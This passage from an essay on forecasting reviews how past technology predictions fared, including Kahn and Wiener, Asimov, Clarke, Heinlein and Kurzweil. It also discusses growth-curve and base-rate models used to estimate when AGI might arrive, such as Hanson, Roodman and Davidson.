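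Electricity "too cheap to meter" would be sold for a flat charge, as unmetered water is, because measuring each household's use wouldn't be worth the trouble. Strauss was wrong even in this sense, because cheap uranium lowers only the fuel bill, which is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. Customers mostly pay for building and financing the power station and for the wires to their homes. The reactors did work, and several countries came to rely on them.

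Molecular nanotechnology is harder to classify. In a 1986 book the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build objects molecule by molecule, and warned that some might copy themselves out of control. When he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected the technology by 2010. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that living cells already build things with molecular machinery. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council judged that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems might achieve. Most of the money labelled "nanotechnology" went to chemistry and new materials, so the disagreement ended more from neglect than from any decisive experiment.

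Supersonic airliners carried paying passengers and then disappeared. Concorde flew commercially from January 1976 until October 2003, but only 14 of the aircraft entered service. The US Congress had stopped funding a larger American rival in 1971. Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet, and its sonic boom led governments to restrict supersonic flight over land, which ruled out many of the best routes. Like the Moon bases many people expected after Apollo, supersonic travel needed customers who would keep paying for it.

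Inventors have built flying cars since the 1920s. *The Perils of Prediction* opens with a 1950 vision of the year 2000 in which family helicopters are common and dirty plates dissolve in hot water. But flying cars are usually poor cars and expensive aircraft, their drivers need a pilot's licence, and most neighbours would dislike the noise.

Governments sometimes abandon a technology that has worked. Between 1961 and 1973 the United States carried out 27 nuclear tests to see whether bombs could dig harbours, release natural gas or do other civilian work. One explosion in Nevada made a crater about a hundred metres deep but also spread fallout, and the programme ended without digging a harbour.

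None of these projects is known to have been physically impossible. Buckminster Fuller, the designer who popularised the geodesic dome, came closer to promising something impossible. According to Dan Luu, a programmer who has reviewed the track records of well-known futurists, Fuller expected radio to transmit people because atoms and radio waves both have frequencies.

Failed promises are therefore weak evidence that AGI is impossible. They give more reason to doubt predicted arrival dates, as with fusion, and to doubt that enough people would pay for it, as with Concorde.

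### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

Scored collections of forecasts avoid relying on hand-picked examples. The best-known collection comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that made Kahn the leading professional futurist of his day. It lists a hundred technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate every item on Kahn and Wiener's list from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the items met that threshold.

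The highest ratings went to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. The four worst forecasts were two of human hibernation, one of cheap missile defence, and one of the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, which American engineers were still testing when the book came out.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, but no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes this to trends that forecasters could extend, since computing power was already rising and its cost falling in 1967. Each fall in cost also let more people experiment, which helped to keep the trends going. Other fields lacked such steady trends. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (2007) reviews five decades of American forecasts and describes a mixed record. Technologies for integrating factories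 disappointed in the 1980s, while others did much better than expected.

Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, also looks back at 1960s futurology, but he argues that electronics is exceptional and has misled people into exaggerating how fast everything else changes. Albright's 80% is weak support for predictions that AGI will arrive soon, even though AI runs on computers. The best-rated forecasts, such as business computers and lasers, mostly extended things that already existed in 1967, whereas AGI would be a new kind of machine.

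Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, asks how confident Kahn and Wiener were in their forecasts. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which may just mean that they thought most of the items had a good chance of happening. Muehlhauser rejects this reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which is a probability between 17% and 83%. If the hundred innovations on the main list were more likely than that, Kahn and Wiener expected at least 83 of them to happen, but about 45 did.

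Kahn and Wiener also wrote that their book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser takes this to apply to the book's broad scenarios, since a list of things "very likely" to happen is hard to read as anything but prediction. That seems right, but we still can't tell whether 45% was better than an ordinary engineer would have managed, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts to rate the same hundred items.

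The panel's judges also disagreed, most of all about vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, later scored the list himself. He judged that 49% of the items had clearly happened by the end of the century and that another 25% were close. Counting the close ones would raise the score to 74%.

### Why old forecasts are hard to mark

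In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence on forecasts of ten years or more. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. The few systematic studies he found had serious flaws, and he decided that scoring other old forecasts himself wouldn't be worth the effort. He then commissioned a new study from researchers whose methods he admired, but found its results hard to learn from too.

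Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. Another from the same year was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000. A chess computer might qualify, depending on what the forecaster meant by IQ.

Precise forecasts raise a different problem, because the same error can reasonably be judged in several ways. A 1972 forecast had carbon dioxide in the air reaching 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. A strict scorer would mark that wrong, while a lenient one would accept it because the error was under 3%. But the level in 1972 was already about 327, so the forecast overstated the increase by about a quarter. A scorer has to choose one of these standards before adding up the results.

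A whole profession can also make the same mistake while giving exact numbers. Berkeley Lab describes a 2002 review of American energy forecasts, many of which had overestimated how much energy the country would use by 2000. According to the review, forecasters underestimated how much surprises outside their models could matter.

Even a well-defined hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were, because anyone can score highly by predicting that the population will grow. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by giving experts questions with fixed sets of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay the same. He could then compare their accuracy with that of a "dart-throwing chimp" that picked answers at random. But most of the "long-term" questions he reported on in 2005 looked only three to five years ahead, and forecasts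 of technology decades away rarely come with a list of possible answers.

Muehlhauser also found that forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and had little reason to be careful, because most studies had no plan to check the results. Calibration can't be judged without stated confidence, since a forecaster who is right half the time is very well calibrated if they gave each prediction a 50% chance but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%.

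### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the same foundation, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. The economist Tyler Cowen asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future, if they weren't selected for being famous for getting big things right. Karnofsky commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had written a lot about future technology but were famous for their fiction.

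Arb gathered 475 files covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction and searched them for predictions. Its scorers marked each prediction as correct or incorrect, with a third category for ambiguous cases and near misses. They also graded its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. It offered five dollars for each correction to its spreadsheet that it accepted.

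The table gives Karnofsky's counts for predictions at least thirty years ahead. His hit rate leaves out the doubtful cases, and the stricter rate counts them as wrong.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Stricter rate | Hard predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
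| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got some of his points for predicting that there would be no time travel. He wrote in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would conquer it.

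Clarke made well over half the predictions, so any pooled figure mostly reflects his record. When he forecast what technology would be able to do, leaving aside its effects on business and culture, he was right 85 times and wrong 82 times. This suggests that a scientifically well-informed optimist is about as likely to be right as wrong. It doesn't refute Clarke's first law, which is about what is possible rather than when it will happen.

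Karnofsky concludes that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein did about as well at forecasting as a thoughtful person does at most things, and that their records are no reason to give up on long-range forecasting. He also thinks forecasts about AI deserve more trust than theirs, because people have spent thousands of hours on them and stated their uncertainty in numbers. He argues that even being right about hard questions half the time would be enough to take a warning about this century seriously.

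That last step is sound as support for a warning, because people take precautions against much less likely events, but it is weaker as support for any particular forecast. Asimov's best result, five correct out of six, covers only his hard, dated predictions about technology, and six cases are too few to show much skill. Karnofsky admits he has no numerical standard for a "fine" record and instead reads the predictions and judges how hard they were.

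### Luu's stricter marking

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as worded. Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu gave no percentages for the others, mainly because their predictions were too vague, too few or too far in the future.

Luu thinks most of these futurists applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to fields they barely understood. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year annually within ten years. At the faster rate, people's remaining life expectancy would keep rising as they aged. But Luu puts the real increase at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from preventing early deaths in poorer countries,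 which adds little to the longest lives.

Luu also found that futurists rarely studied their mistakes. A futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right can still advertise 20 successes, and few people will check the other 480.

For comparison, Luu chose forecasters he remembered as accurate, a method he admits could bias the comparison. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right. Luu also admires memos that Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives wrote in the 1990s, although their timing was too vague to score. Yegge and the executives knew their subjects in detail, but not every insider did as well. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive when the iPhone was launched, said there was "no chance" that it would win a significant share of the market.

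### Why the scorers disagree

Kurzweil's scores vary widely with the scorer's standards. A widely repeated claim puts his accuracy at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Luu checked the list cited by an article making the claim and found 4 correct out of the 59 he could rate. Adding three that a more generous reader might accept gives 7 out of 62, or 11%. Those doubtful cases therefore explain little of the gap, most of which comes from how strictly the scorer reads the other predictions. For example, Kurzweil expected that by the early 2000s answering machines would routinely screen calls by asking questions. Luu marks such a prediction as wrong if only a prototype existed or if the product came years later.

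Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong, who had also assessed old predictions about AI, rated Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". Karnofsky reports that 52% were rated "false", and that "false" and "weakly false" together outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" by almost three to one. Luu objects that these percentages pool all the ratings. Volunteers could skip questions, so a prediction that many people rated counted for more than one that few did. When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction instead, 3 of the 105 predictions were closest to "true" and 32 were closest to "false".

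Luu also criticises Karnofsky's reading of the Arb results for leaving near misses out of the total, as if those predictions had never been made. Arb's scorers also marked as correct some passages that Luu would not count as predictions, including a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. A statement that something "may well" happen can't turn out false, so marking it correct is not evidence of accuracy.

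Luu is right on these points, and the table above shows that how doubtful cases are scored can alone lower a hit rate by up to nine percentage points. But even on the stricter count, the three writers' hit rates are several times those of Luu's futurists, and Luu expects the three would still do better under his own rules. Part of the difference must come from the forecasts themselves. Many of Clarke's correct predictions were of undramatic progress, such as orbiting machines exploring the planets before anything landed, whereas Kurzweil expected almost everything to speed up.

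Luu's method has weaknesses too. He did most of the marking himself, and the list he used for Kurzweil left out some well-known predictions, including his 1990 forecast that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which came true in 1997. Strict marking also suits some purposes better than others. An investor who needs to know whether a product will exist in 2030 should treat a prediction that is ten years early as a failure, but a government preparing for a new danger might find the same prediction useful.

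Karnofsky and Luu are partly answering different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can foresee anything about the distant future, and a 40% hit rate on unusual predictions suggests they can. Luu asks whose methods to trust, and finds that impressive reports and stated probabilities don't help if they rest on a guess. He argues that the main forecast Karnofsky relies on depends heavily on how much cheaper computing will become, an estimate that nobody with deep expertise in chips had supplied.

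### Scoring work from 2025 and 2026

One remedy is to seal a list of forecasts and score all of them later. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) finds that people seldom do this, even after promising to. An earlier study predicted exceptional growth after 2018 for ten research communities and announced that the predictions would be scored once data through 2021 became available. The 2026 paper found no record of that scoring.

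Most researchers instead test a method on old data, pretending not to know what came later. For example, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a language-processing program on 3.3 million materials science abstracts. Its top fifty candidates were eight times as likely as a random material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. The result is impressive, but researchers can keep adjusting a method until it works on old data, which they can't do with a sealed list.

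Automated scoring may make larger collections practical. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer asked OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long since overtaken, to extract and score the predictions in one Asimov article. The model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those the same score, though it was generally harsher than Arb's human scorers. The number of predictions it extracted varied from 12 to 17 between runs, so automation doesn't remove the problem of deciding what counts as a prediction.

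HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026) covers a much larger collection. It extracted 14,035 forecasts made since 2008 on Hacker News, an online forum popular with programmers, and found that 41% of the 5,807 it had graded "came true cleanly". That is close to the rates for Kahn and Wiener and for Clarke, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because forecasting a week ahead is far easier than forecasting thirty years ahead. One of the successes the site displays is a forecast from 12 November 2026 that Anthropic would probably go public that month, which it did a week later.

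Newspapers usually revisit old forecasts less systematically. Pal (2026), in *The Washington Post predicted how tech will advance 50 years ago*, highlights successful predictions of smartphones, solar energy and gene editing from a 1976 feature about life in 2026. Axios' *Prognosticating in 1999* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans in a Pew survey expected ordinary people to travel in space by 2050, and comments that this "didn't quite pan out", although 2050 is still 24 years away.

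Forecasters who score their own predictions can also be tempted to change the scoring to suit the results. Rodney Brooks, who has been publicly scoring his 2018 technology predictions, added a category for developments that seem to have arrived sooner than he expected but aren't what their promoters had promised. One example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which he doesn't think drive themselves the way the industry said they would. The category may be fair, but he created it after seeing the outcomes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly everyone had expected too little of AI over the previous 18 months, the opposite of Kahn and Wiener's error.

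### Who has scored the sceptics?

Nearly all of these collections score promises. Kahn and Wiener's 45% hit rate measures how often two enthusiasts were right, so we can't use it to fill in the row of dismissals in the invented example. To fill in that row, someone would have to collect what sceptics said would not happen and score it in the same way. A small set to start with is Kahn and Wiener's list of ten "radical possibilities" that they did not expect by 2000, "or perhaps ever". Albright's panel rated the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought likely.

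The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Luu includes among his accurate forecasters, has a betting record that is the nearest thing to a scored record of a sceptic's forecasts. Caplan looks for people who make extravagant claims and offers to bet against them on precise terms. By his own count, he had won all 23 of his settled bets. He only narrowly won his 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, as Britain left on 31 January 2020.

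Caplan's record shows that dismissals can be very reliable when the sceptic picks his targets and sets a date. It doesn't show how he would have done if he had been forced to bet against every proposed technology, including the aeroplane. Luu adds that someone who bets as Caplan does will never predict a great change until it is already very likely. A sceptic could therefore win dozens of bets in a row and still lose the most important one.

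## Base rates and growth curves drawn from the past

Scored forecasts measure how well people judge the future. Some researchers have tried to rely less on judgement by calculating a date or a probability from a long historical record, such as that of the world economy's size. Most of these calculations are about economic growth, so they bear on AGI only if AGI would change the economy as much as farming or industry did.

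### Growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the past two million years into growth modes, during each of which the economy doubled at a roughly steady pace. Hanson, an economist, used 54 estimates of total world output. The early ones are population estimates, because people then lived close to subsistence and output rose only when population did.

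To join one mode to the next, he combined the output of the old economy, x, with that of the new one, y:

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two add up. A larger value makes the switch between them sharper, and a value close to 0 spreads it over a long period. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and only 0.094 for the change to industry.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part of the economy | Speed-up over the mode before |
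|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson then considered what would happen if the next growth mode brought a similar speed-up. Dividing 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by 144 gives a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, and dividing it by 246 gives 1.3 weeks. He got a third figure, 2.1 weeks, by comparing the hunting era with the growth of animal brains, the largest of which had doubled in size about every 34 million years. He called the result a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

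The precision is an accident, because the economy has made only two such transitions and two numbers can easily lie close together by chance. If we treat the two speed-ups as random draws from a bell curve (on a logarithmic scale) and apply the textbook formula for predicting a third, the 95% range for the next doubling time runs from about 49 minutes to about 12 years, which is longer than the doubling time of the industrial mode itself.

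The forecast also depends on how Hanson combined the growth modes. He tried a version that adds four steady growth curves, which fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. In that version, the industry mode doubles every 15 years, and an extra mode that he found hard to interpret doubles every 58. The next doubling time is then 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past speed-up repeats. The choice of version can therefore change the forecast from two weeks to four years.

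Dates are even harder to predict. When Hanson assumed that each growth mode multiplies the economy by a similar amount before the next begins, he found that the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed when he revised the paper in 2000. A different assumption gave 2067 or 2075. He also refitted both versions of his model using only data up to 1900. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, but the version he prefers predicted only 22-fold.

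Growth since then has also fallen short of what his preferred version predicts. It makes 2020 the midpoint of the change to industry, when the growth rate should be the average of the old and new rates, or about 5.5% a year. Working backwards from that rate implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled.

In the abstract of another version of his paper, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century. He argues that the prediction deserves to be taken seriously because similar predictions before farming and industry would have seemed just as fantastic. That is true, but it repeats the argument from past dismissals. Showing that a strange forecast can come true falls far short of showing that this one will.

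### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises with size, so the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The best-known example appeared in *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian American physicist, and two colleagues collected two dozen estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

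where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles every time half of the remaining years go by. The typical error over two thousand years was only about 7%.

The date 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026) explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

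In the middle of 2025, with 1.37 years remaining, the formula gives 179 billion divided by 1.37^0.99, or 131 billion people. The real population was about 8.2 billion, a sixteenth of that. For the end of 2025, the formula gives 205 billion.

| Middle of the year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
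| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

A historian quoted by Gibbs says the formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. The population totals support him, but the growth trend had broken earlier. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Under the formula, it should have been 1.7% in 1968 and risen to 3% by 1993. The real population was above the formula's curve when its growth rate began to fall, so the curve took another 25 years to overtake it. Someone who checked only the totals in 1990 would have thought the formula still worked, even though the growth rate had been falling for two decades.

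The trend broke because people had fewer children. For most of history, better technology fed more people, who produced more technology, so growth could reinforce itself. In the late twentieth century, rising wealth went along with smaller families in most of the world, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth. The curve was also approaching a biological limit. By 2006 it required the population to double in about ten years, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility.

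Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to extend a fixed formula when people can adapt. The paper recommended holding the average family to a little over two children, and the world has since come close to that without anyone managing it. It would therefore be unfair to score the paper as a failed forecast. It is still a good test of the method, because its curve fitted two thousand years of data but failed within a decade of publication.

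In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) refitted the data and found that the hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000. Before that, growth was much slower and followed a different curve. Instead of a date at which population becomes infinite, he predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. That peak may already be too low. The World Bank figure he uses for 2023 is 8.062 billion, and if the population grows by about 70 million a year, it would pass his peak in 2026.

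### Roodman's model of world output

World output has slowed less than population, so the hyperbolic curve might still work there. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for Open Philanthropy, tests this on estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Leaving out the random part, his model is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how much growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. If B is 0, growth is steady and output never becomes infinite. Any B above 0 leads to infinity at some finite date, and B = 1 is close to von Foerster's case. Roodman's estimate is 0.55.

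With that value, each doubling of the economy multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. Output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. If the model held exactly from there, the next three doublings would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and infinitely many would fit into about 41 years, ending around 2060. Roodman's fit to the whole record gives a median estimate of 2047, give or take 16 years. That is earlier than 2060 because recent growth has been slower than his curve.

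Roodman gives an economic reason for the speed-up. If the world doubles its workers, factories and skills over a generation, output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, output quadruples, because everyone can use the same new ideas. The world can then invest four times as much, enough in his example to triple every input, and output rises another ninefold. Standard growth models avoid this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate however rich the world becomes.

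Roodman also added random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, hoping that infinite output would become possible but not certain. But the model put the chance of avoiding it at 1 in 10⁶⁹. That isn't a real probability, since output can't become infinite. The number is so extreme only because the equation has no way to level off. Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the model leaves out something that matters at very high growth. When he let growth use up natural resources in a simpler version of the model, the explosion turned into a collapse.

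The model did badly when Roodman tested it. For each date, he fitted it to the earlier data only, simulated many possible futures, and looked at where the real figure fell among them. If the model is right, the real figure should be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the simulations. But the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, which has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening for any three given dates. All four figures since 1990 were low. The Industrial Revolution was a sharper break than a smooth curve allows, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier.

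### How good are the early figures?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that most figures for growth before modern times are too unreliable to support any curve. Kremer's 1993 paper, which made the hyperbolic theory respectable, used population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE that seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an ancient trend. He thinks a single change from one kind of economy to another fits at least as well. His estimates of B for population up to 1700 ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for steady growth.

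In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed that the evidence for accelerating population growth depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. If population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same rate would have produced 13,000-fold growth over the ten thousand years before the year 1. The usual estimates put that earlier growth at roughly fiftyfold, so growth must have accelerated. But if the population in the year 1 was larger than historians think, and it only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives hundredfold growth, and most of the evidence for acceleration disappears.

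Christiano agreed that this part of the record was too noisy to use, but he changed his mind little. A model with three separate growth modes should fit better than a smooth curve because it has more adjustable parameters, yet Christiano thought it fitted the years after 1500 badly. Garfinkel replied that a long transition between two modes would produce the pattern seen in those years.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals 1, although any B above 0 sends the curve to infinity in finite time. He was open to the idea that growth speeds up in bursts, but he said this should not reassure anyone, because a growth mode with a doubling time of a few weeks might give way to a still faster one within days.

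Garfinkel's criticism also undermines a popular version of the story, Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*. The post describes economic history as a "near-perfect straight line" pointing to the early twenty-first century, and imagines an ancient Egyptian economist drawing the same line. Modern scholars produced the Egyptian figures, sometimes with a theory of population growth in mind. If a theory helped fill gaps in the data, a curve based on that theory will fit the data well.

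That leaves a few centuries of usable data, in which growth rose and then stopped rising. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains how the forecast depends on the way we interpret the past. If the past is one accelerating curve, growth should soon pick up again. If it is a sequence of growth modes, the present pace could continue for a long time and then give way to a much faster one.

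### Adams's 2025 and the dispute over S-curves

Henry Adams's date of 2025 has also passed. He got it from a rule that the length of each phase of human thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous one. According to Fisher and Severini, he drew his separate "Law of Acceleration" from coal output in 1904, but that law can't produce such a date by itself, because a quantity that doubles every ten years never reaches infinity.

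Henry Adams supposed that a mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electrical phase would then last √300, or about 17 years, and the next √17, or about 4, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted 400 years instead, the later phases would last 20 and 4.5 years, and the limit would fall around 2025. Changing the guess about when one phase ended moved the result by about a century. Since his first answer was 1921, the later date is not good evidence that Adams foresaw the rapid AI progress of the 2020s.

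Kurzweil and Modis disagree about a more ordinary kind of curve. On an S-curve, growth slows as a quantity approaches a ceiling:

growth rate = r × (1 − N/K)

Here r is the early growth rate, N is the present level and K is the ceiling. When N is a tenth of K, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth. Suppose growth that began at 10% a year is now measured at 9%, give or take one percentage point. The true rate could still be 10%, which would show no sign of a ceiling, or it could be 8%, which would put the ceiling at only five times the present level. People can therefore look at the same data and disagree in good faith about whether it is an exponential or the lower half of an S-curve.

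Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that a new one takes over each time, so that "a cascade of S-curves" produces exponential growth overall. Growth stays exponential only if the new technologies arrive on time and raise the ceiling by enough. If each had a ceiling ten times higher than the last but took longer to arrive, overall progress would slow down. Modis expects technological change as a whole to level off too. Fitting curves to past data can't settle this, because he and Kurzweil disagree about inventions that nobody has made yet. Ceilings are hard to guess even when there is an obvious maximum, as Modis's 72% for internet adoption showed.

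### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A base rate is how often something has happened within a reference class, the set of past cases we compare a new one to. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) uses base rates to estimate when AGI will arrive. He defines AGI strictly, as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counts from 1956, when a summer meeting at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field.

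Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes the model as a sequence of attempts, each of which succeeds or fails. In the simplest version, every year is one attempt:

chance of AGI next year = 1 ÷ (1/f + n)

- f is the chance of success in the first year.
- n is the number of years that have already failed.

The formula treats the yearly chance as fixed but unknown. Each failed year is evidence that the chance is low, so the estimate falls. In the die-rolling example the chance was known, so past failures didn't change the estimate. The French mathematician Laplace proposed a similar rule with f set to one half, which would have given the founders of AI an even chance of finishing in the first year. Davidson lets the forecaster choose a more sensible f.

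Suppose the first-year chance of AGI, f, is 1 in 300, and 1957 is the first full year. If nothing built by the end of 2026 counts as AGI, then n = 70 years have passed without it, and the chance of AGI within the next m years is m ÷ (1/f + n + m − 1).

- In 1957: 1/300, or 0.33%.
- In 2027, after 70 failures: 1/370, or 0.27%.
- At some point from 2027 to 2036: 10/379, or 2.6%.

The same calculation at the end of 2020, with 64 failures and 16 years to go, would have given a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The 70 failures are only mild evidence of difficulty, because a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gave success by the end of 2026 a 19% chance to begin with.

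The choice of f, the chance of success in the first year, matters much more than the later arithmetic. Setting it at 1 in 50 gives a 7.8% chance of AGI in the ten years from 2027, while 1 in 1,000 gives 0.9%. After trying several versions, Davidson estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and thought other reasonable choices could give anything from 1% to 18%.

Part of that spread comes from what counts as an attempt. Besides calendar years, Davidson considered counting researchers' working years or the computing power used to develop AI. In calendar years, the next decade adds only a seventh to the seventy years already gone. But if the number of researchers grows by 10% a year, the next ten years will contain about 1.6 times as much research as all the years before them, so the same history of failure is much weaker evidence about the decade ahead.

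### Choosing a reference class

To choose f, a forecaster has to decide what AGI resembles. The table below uses figures from the cases already described. The first row applies Davidson's formula with 70 failed years and a first-year chance that would make 45% of innovations arrive within 33 years. The other rows assume a constant rate, and the last also assumes that the world economy doubles every 19 years.

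| Reference class | Past record | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" innovations | 45 of 100 in 33 years | 8% |
| Economic transformations since the last ice age | 2 in 12,000 years | 0.2% |
| Economic transformations in Hanson's whole record | 2 in 2,000,000 years | 0.001% |
| The same, counted by doublings of world output | 2 in about 26 doublings | 4% |

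The last three rows describe the same two events, the rise of farming and the rise of industry. Counting economic growth instead of years raises the estimate about four-thousandfold over the whole record. Growth seems the better choice, because a year in the Stone Age contained far fewer people and ideas than a year today. But that reasoning relies on a theory about what causes transformations, which a base rate was supposed to let us avoid. Most of the successes on Kahn and Wiener's list extended things that existed in 1967, so 8% is probably too high for a new kind of machine.

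Davidson's method also leaves out nearly everything we know about AI progress. Apart from choices such as f, its only input is that AGI has not yet arrived. The formula with yearly attempts would give the same answer for 2027 even if the best program in the world still played draughts badly. For example, suppose a forecaster had counted attempts at atomic energy from 1903, with the same first-year chance of 1 in 300. In January 1939 he would have put the chance of a bomb by the end of 1945 at about 2%. The discovery of fission a few weeks earlier had made that figure worthless, but the formula has no input for such a discovery. A base rate like this is a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at the technology, and it should count for less as direct evidence comes in.

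### The search for sudden jumps

AI Impacts has also studied whether individual technologies advance in sudden jumps. Its researchers took a measure of performance, such as the length of the longest bridge or the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and extended the earlier trend. They then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each advance equaled. For example, if a measure had been improving by 2% a year and one invention multiplied it by eight, the advance would equal ln 8 ÷ ln 1.02, or about 105 years of progress.

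"Discontinuous Progress in History: An Update", published by AI Impacts in 2020, examined 37 trends and found ten events that caused large and robust jumps. A jump was large if it equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if it remained clear under different readings of the earlier trend. The ten events included the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the giant steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987.

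About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. That share overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers picked many of the trends because they suspected a jump. Averaged over all the years in the data, a trend had roughly a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, or 1% per decade.

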